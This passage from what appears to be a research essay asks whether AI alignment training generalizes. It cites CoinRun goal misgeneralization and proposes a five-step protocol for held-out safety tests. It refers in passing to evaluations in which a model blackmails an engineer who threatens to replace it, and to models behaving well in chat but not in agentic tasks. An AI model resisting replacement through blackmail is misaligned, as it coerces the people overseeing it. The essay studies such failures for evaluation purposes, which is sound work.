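where $\tau$ is what the agent did, $R$ is a possible goal and $\eta(R)$ is the goal's probability beforehand. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every test, no amount of testing changes the odds between them. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" were such a pair until the researchers built levels with a wall that agents could pass through. The trained agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going every time. The network that estimated future reward during training had learned the other goal, and gave its highest values just before the wall.

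Situations are also much harder to sort than images. Three annotators could apply one rule about texture and agree on most pictures, but nobody knows which features of a situation matter in the way texture does for images. The subject may matter, or whether the model has tools, or whether the model or the user faces the dilemma. The advice conversations are far from the blackmail test by some of these measures and close by others. A forum post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, gives the example of a fork with six tines, which may be ordinary in every other respect and still fall outside the training data in the one respect that matters.

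*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two assumptions that developers make: that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, and that it survives when the model gets new tools and surrounding software. The second receives less attention, although the paper cites a case in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks.

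Finally, a model may lack the ability to recognise sketches, whereas a model that blackmails an engineer is already able to send a polite reply instead. Changing which action a model chooses may take far fewer examples than teaching it a new ability. That would fit both the effect of moving the coin in only 2% of levels and the ease with which training on insecure code changes a model's behaviour. It would also make good results easier to undo.

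### What a held-out test would require

The experiments on CLIP suggest how to test whether good behaviour reaches situations that training doesn't cover. Taking threats of replacement as the example, researchers would need to do the following:

1. Write a rule for what counts as such a situation, have several people apply it, and measure how often they agree. Ambiguous texts would go into neither group.
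2. Remove these situations from every stage of training, including pretraining. This also applies to synthetic data, because a model that has learned about such threats can pass on the lesson in the examples it writes.
3. Train one comparison model after removing an equal amount of random text, and another after putting varying amounts of the removed text back.
4. Check that the model without the removed text still understands the situation and can carry out both the good and the bad action. Otherwise, a harmless result may only show that it didn't see how to do harm.
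5. Test on several held-out kinds of situation at different distances from the training data, and vary incidental details such as the format of the answer.

The fifth step matters partly because of rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 tests. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet. Kutasov and colleagues similarly caution that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% result on their agentic tests doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

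None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions. Tice and colleagues filtered the pretraining data and retrained, but they used a list of terms to remove text about AI in general, so besides seeing fewer bad examples, their filtered model may have known less about the situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues held out whole subjects, but only from 5% of one training stage. Each of the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, some 70 times as many GPU hours as a small CLIP model, and was still too weak for long tasks with tools. Researchers can therefore test what small models choose in written scenarios, but the behaviour that matters most appears only in models that take far more compute to retrain.
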